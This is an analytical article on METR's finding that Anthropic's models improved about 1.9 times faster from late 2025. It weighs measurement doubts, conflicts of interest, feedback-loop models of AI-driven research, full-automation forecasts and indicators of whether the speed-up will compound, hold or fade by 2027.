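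Anthropic published two more estimates in the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which documents the model's abilities and risks, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, according to thezvi. A doubling was possible but not established. Anthropic reported a speed-up of about 1.7 times in the later system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

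Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. Whether she is right depends partly on whether the threshold compares current progress with past progress or with progress without AI. On METR's central figures, Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. That meets a standard of two years of past progress in one year, but not a standard that requires AI alone to double the pace. Rodriguez's description mentions both AI's contribution and the total progress, so it could support either reading.

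McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

### Could the measurement be misleading?

Salvaggio's objection to benchmarks applies to AECI, which consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, which developers also use to train their models. If Anthropic started to train on more of these tasks in late 2025, the index would rise faster even if the company's models improved no faster at anything else. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, so it limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But it also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

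The choice of baseline may matter more. METR gives several reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speedup look larger. For example, if Anthropic gained 10 index points a year when a more typical company would have gained 14, a later gain of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace but only about 1.4 times the typical one.

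This example resembles a result that Bot Mutiny reports. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Progress is faster than before on either figure, and METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, so that their earlier scores rose faster than their models' real abilities. That would make the baseline too steep and 1.4 too low. The second explanation would better support METR's main estimate, but outsiders have no good way to tell which is right.

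### Dependence on unreleased models

Much of the evidence that AI capability is now rising faster comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test independently. The Indian Express lists three such models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. All three finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi considers it valid to read the public models alone as showing a single jump in capability, with Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate.

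The internal models are evidence against that reading. After a single jump, the slope should fall back towards its old value as later models come out, but the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newer models. The internal models are also worth including because they show what the company can do now and are the ones that help its researchers. Leaving them out would make the evidence easier to check, but released models only show what the company could do some months earlier.

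### One company's progress

Anthropic's acceleration doesn't show that AI progress as a whole has accelerated. Suppose the leading company gains a steady 15 points a year. A rival that starts level with it gains 10 points a year for two years, falling 10 points behind, and then gains 20 points a year for two years and catches up. The rival's pace has doubled, but the best available model has improved at the same rate throughout. The rival may have caught up by adopting methods others had already discovered, which is easier than finding new ones.

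Catching up is probably only part of the explanation. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's three internal models are better than any public model, so the company has gone beyond what rivals have released. But a fair comparison would include rivals' unreleased models too. The ECI's steady rise to September 2026 is also weaker evidence against a wider acceleration than it seems, because public scores leave out the internal models that raised METR's estimate.

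The 1.4 figure for all developers suggests a smaller speed-up across the industry, although it includes Anthropic's models. If AI tools caused Anthropic's speed-up, other companies with similar tools should eventually speed up too. They might not if the cause was instead an unusually slow start or a better training method at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's interests and METR's independence

Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had already filed its prospectus with the US financial regulator when thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed the company's policies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the sale would follow later in November and might be the largest ever. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its products are improving twice as fast as before.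 Anthropic also chose what METR could see and publish.

But Anthropic also has reasons to understate its acceleration. Crossing the threshold brings costly precautions and invites regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive was publicly calling for the industry to slow down while METR was working. In August, the company's public wording was more reassuring than its private assessment, the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to impress investors. McCandlish says the collaboration began earlier in the year and METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

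METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. However, Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data, and METR depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased systems. This dependence is unlikely to have decided the result, because METR had criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and disputed the company's wording again in the companion review. thezvi also points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their conclusions are more credible because they changed their minds after seeing the data.

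METR's independence makes its analysis more likely to be honest, but doesn't help when the data have several plausible interpretations. If METR could repeat its investigation at a second company, it could test whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. A company with a faster start and no upcoming share sale would be especially informative.

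## Will the speed-up compound, hold or fade?

In November 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before led several forecasters to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, explains part of the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from the near-doubling in pace and works out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

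### How much uplift does a doubled pace require?

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress while training compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must more than double, because it has to supply the whole increase. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If they used to supply half, they must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, because METR is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

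Researchers also need compute for experiments, which Cotra treats as about as important as labour. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 then requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9, the square of the speed-up.

That is enough to double the pace but not to keep it doubled, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. In the past, hiring and additional compute made up for the growing difficulty of research. The number of researchers still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift after several months is about 10, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. She finds this surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic such a large speed-up.

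The agreement is weak evidence because METR gave the staff polls little weight. The required uplift also depends heavily on labour's share of research input. If that share is only a third, as OpenAI's spending suggests, the uplift would have to be 8 to 27 from the start. Anyone who finds those figures implausible has reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling.

The standard model of research shows how fast uplift would have to grow. To keep algorithms improving at twice the old pace, research input must grow at twice its old rate. Suppose that staff and compute make research input triple every year. It must now grow ninefold, so AI has to supply an extra factor of three, and if labour counts for half, that takes a ninefold rise in uplift every year. Other rates of growth give these results, if algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress:

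| Growth in uplift per year | Long-run pace of algorithmic progress | Long-run pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 times the old pace | 1.0 times the old pace |
| 3-fold | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6.6-fold | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 9-fold | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 27-fold | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |

Keeping overall progress at twice the old pace is therefore very hard. If uplift jumped to 6.25 and stayed there, the pace would double at first but fall to about 1.35 times the old pace after six months and 1.2 times after a year.

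In polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4 in March and 12 in October, equivalent to 6.6-fold growth a year. If they overestimated by the same factor both times, this growth rate is still correct. Growth at that rate would keep overall progress at about 1.6 times the old pace, which suggests that the speed-up mostly holds. But the polls covered different groups of people and different models, so the growth rate is only a rough guide.

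### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra considers it a reasonable default that AI will keep speeding up researchers as it becomes more capable. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She doesn't treat this as established, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

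The extrapolation depends heavily on how quickly the pace rises. Suppose Anthropic now takes six months to make what used to be a year's progress. If the pace doubles each time it completes another such year, the next ones take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so any number of them fit into 12 months. If the pace rises by only a quarter each time, they take 6, 4.8, 3.8 months and so on. Anthropic would then make about 2.3 years of progress in the next 12 months, hardly more than the two it would make at a constant pace.

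The public data don't show which case is closer to the truth. METR fitted a straight line to the scores since October 2025, which would describe a one-off speed-up. Its estimate rose when it added newer models, which could be an early sign of compounding or scatter in the scores.

According to thezvi, METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic improvements would significantly limit progress in the next 12 months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, it wasn't confident in this assessment because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more data. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

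Other forecasters also changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, say they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They calculate from METR's figures that AI's effect on progress is five months ahead of their original scenario.

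thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. All these revisions rely heavily on the same METR report, so they are not independent evidence that it is right.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff and compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research input, and more research input leads to better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives the strength of the whole loop:

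loop strength = returns to research × research input added per ECI point × ECI points added by better algorithms

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the ECI points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, and the fractional increase in research input from each ECI point. They use 1 for the first. For the second, they find that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and assume that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds just as much. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if each ECI point adds about 15% to research input. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

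They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. The estimate compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Trials at that time had not clearly shown any benefit from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

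Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures labour uplift rather than total research input. Allowing for this, and using lower estimates of uplift, makes the loop considerably weaker:

| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Labour's exponent | Research input added per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
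| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | ½ | 4% | 0.28 |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa) | ½ | 3% | 0.19 |
| 1.55-fold (Greenblatt) | ½ | 1.4% | 0.09 |

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale, close to the values in the last two rows.

Another method, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, can give the same range. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much to a company as 15% to 30% more AI labour. With the other values unchanged, the loop strength is then between one and two times AI labour's share of research spending. No AI company publishes this share, but if it is 10%, the strength is 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam believes. For the loop to sustain itself, the share would have to be at least half.

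Progress can also accelerate for a while when the loop strength is below 1, as long as the loop keeps getting stronger. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 would eventually take software progress from twice to five times its pace without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

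Anthropic's later staff polls don't show such strengthening. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the company's in-house index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, it gained 17 points between March and October 2026, while reported uplift tripled. Uplift therefore grew by about 7% per point, slightly less than the earlier 9%. But a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the public one, and the polls are unreliable, so the loop could still have grown stronger.

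### Does METR's finding refute Naam?

METR's central figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, AI must be roughly doubling the speed of algorithmic progress. For feedback alone to keep that speed doubled, the loop would need a strength of about 0.5. So if the speed-up lasts, the loop is about half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself, rather than a fifth or a tenth. But a weak loop can also temporarily double the speed when researchers suddenly get much better tools, so Naam could still be right if the speed-up fades.

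Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replied in November that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that finds faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the speed-up came from AI. If the spending includes AI agents, their finding is compatible with METR's conclusion, because a company can speed up research by spending more on AI labour. The only input METR confidently ruled out as the cause was faster growth in training compute.

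### Real research tasks

Naam's other main argument uses OpenAI's own records of how often its models complete real research tasks of different lengths. Even in the easiest group, tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models completed only 86% without human help. From January to July 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the period as a whole.

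These results are far below what benchmarks suggest. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability. Using the rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, Naam extrapolates to about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its GPT-6 Astra. In November, after OpenAI published newer data, he estimated its real horizon at 16 minutes, allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Similar data from Google gave nine minutes. The corresponding benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

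METR acknowledges that its times come from skilled programmers who don't know the project, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. That could explain much of the gap. Naam himself points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the recent pace of one every four months. The size of the gap matters less than the fact that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would suggest.

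The real horizon could understate progress for two reasons. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would keep the success rate down. An attempt that needs one correction also counts as a failure, even if it saved the researcher most of the work. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from this kind of partial help.

The records are better evidence against full automation in the near future. If a project consists of 20 short tasks, each with an 86% chance of success, and nobody corrects any mistakes, the chance of completing all of them is about 5%. An agent that notices its own mistakes would do much better, but the example shows how a system can be useful at every step and still be unable to run a project alone.

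Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will first accelerate at tasks with easily checked answers, including optimising algorithms, and improve more slowly at other work. The feedback loop could then sustain itself even if the resulting systems still lacked the judgement to choose research directions or do much of the work that people pay for.

### How much progress could full automation bring?

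Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate what would happen after AI takes over all of the research. In their model, which Forethought published in August 2025, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its computing power stays fixed. They give these probabilities for how much progress, measured at the recent overall pace, better software alone would bring:

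| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The three-year forecast depends most on the size of the speed-up at full automation. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so an eightfold speed-up would bring four years' worth of overall progress in a year even if the pace then stayed constant. Their estimate draws on interviews and surveys. Five AI researchers expected automation to make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Their average rose to 14 when they estimated each source of speed-up separately.

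The other parameters determine whether progress continues to accelerate after the initial jump, and for how long. Davidson and Houlden put the returns to research between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. They assume that software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. They get this range by estimating how much more efficiently people learn than AI does, then guessing how far AI could surpass human efficiency.

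In the model, returns to research fall by the same amount each time software doubles, reaching zero at the limit. If they start at 1.2, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then slows. If they start at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three quarters of the doublings. The median case is therefore mostly a large one-off speed-up, while making ten years of progress in one year requires both high returns and distant limits.

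Davidson and Houlden don't have much confidence in the exact numbers. Their model leaves out growth in computing power, which would make progress faster. It also leaves out pauses for safety testing and treats labour and experiment compute as fairly good substitutes, which may make the forecast too high. Most importantly, the forecast describes what would happen after full automation, which Anthropic and OpenAI haven't reached, and it doesn't help predict when they will.

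### What if compute, funding or staff grow more slowly?

AI could speed up research considerably without changing the overall trend if other inputs grow more slowly at the same time. The following example uses returns to research of 1 and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. At first, training compute quadruples every year, while staff and experiment compute each triple. Then growth in both kinds of compute slows to a doubling every year. In the last column, AI makes up for this:

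| Growth per year | Before the slowdown | Slower compute, constant uplift | Slower compute, uplift grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Research input | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| Effective compute | 12-fold | 4.9-fold | 12-fold |
| Gain on the ECI | 16 points | 10 points | 16 points |

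In the last column, researchers become six times as productive after one year and 36 times as productive after two, but the ECI rises only as fast as it did before the slowdown. Here, AI is sustaining progress that would otherwise have slowed by more than a third.

Such a slowdown is plausible. AI companies pay for most of their computing with investors' money rather than revenue, so they depend on investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues also mention limits on electricity, and local opposition that stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Eventually the cost could grow too large for the whole economy to support.

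Extra uplift might not replace compute for long, because many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the models would not improve until the company bought more chips.

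Inputs could also grow faster. If Anthropic used its rising revenue to buy compute and hire people more quickly than before, its index might climb even more steeply without AI giving each researcher any more help than it does now.

### What to watch for by late 2027

Anthropic's index gives a baseline of about 29 points a year. Suppose that over the year to October 2027 the pace gradually doubles, stays constant, or falls back to its old level of 15 points a year. The index would then gain:

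| Outcome | First six months | Next six months | Pace at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 17 points | 25 points | 58 points a year |
| Holding | 14.5 points | 14.5 points | 29 points a year |
| Fading | 12 points | 9 points | 15 points a year |

After six months, the outcomes differ by only two or three points, a gap that scatter in the scores could easily hide. They would be much easier to tell apart after a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares straight and curved trends by how well they predict scores that weren't used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. The same test would show whether Anthropic's scores since October 2025 follow a line or a curve, but other advances can also produce a curve, so the test wouldn't identify the cause.

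The best evidence for compounding would be a pace of progress that keeps rising while compute and staff grow no faster than before. Uplift should then rise quickly too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks how long uplift minus one takes to double, since an uplift of one means no benefit. In Anthropic's staff polls, uplift minus one rose from 3 in March to 11 in October, doubling about every four months. Evidence that AI can complete longer real research tasks would also support compounding. If OpenAI's models could reliably complete tasks of several hours without help by late 2027, AI would be much closer to doing research alone.

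A steady gain of about 29 points a year would suggest that the speed-up is holding. If uplift also kept growing, AI would be offsetting either harder research or slower growth in other inputs. Only figures on compute and staff could show which.

If growth slowed towards 15 points a year while compute, staff and the use of AI all kept growing, that would be evidence that the speed-up is fading. It would suggest that research was getting harder faster than AI tools were improving, or that Anthropic had finished catching up. If Anthropic deliberately slowed down, as its chief executive has urged the industry to do, growth in its index might slow in the same way, but that would not be evidence about the strength of the loop.

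Better measurements may also be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. This could provide the missing figures on compute, headcount and spending on AI agents if Anthropic lets METR publish them.
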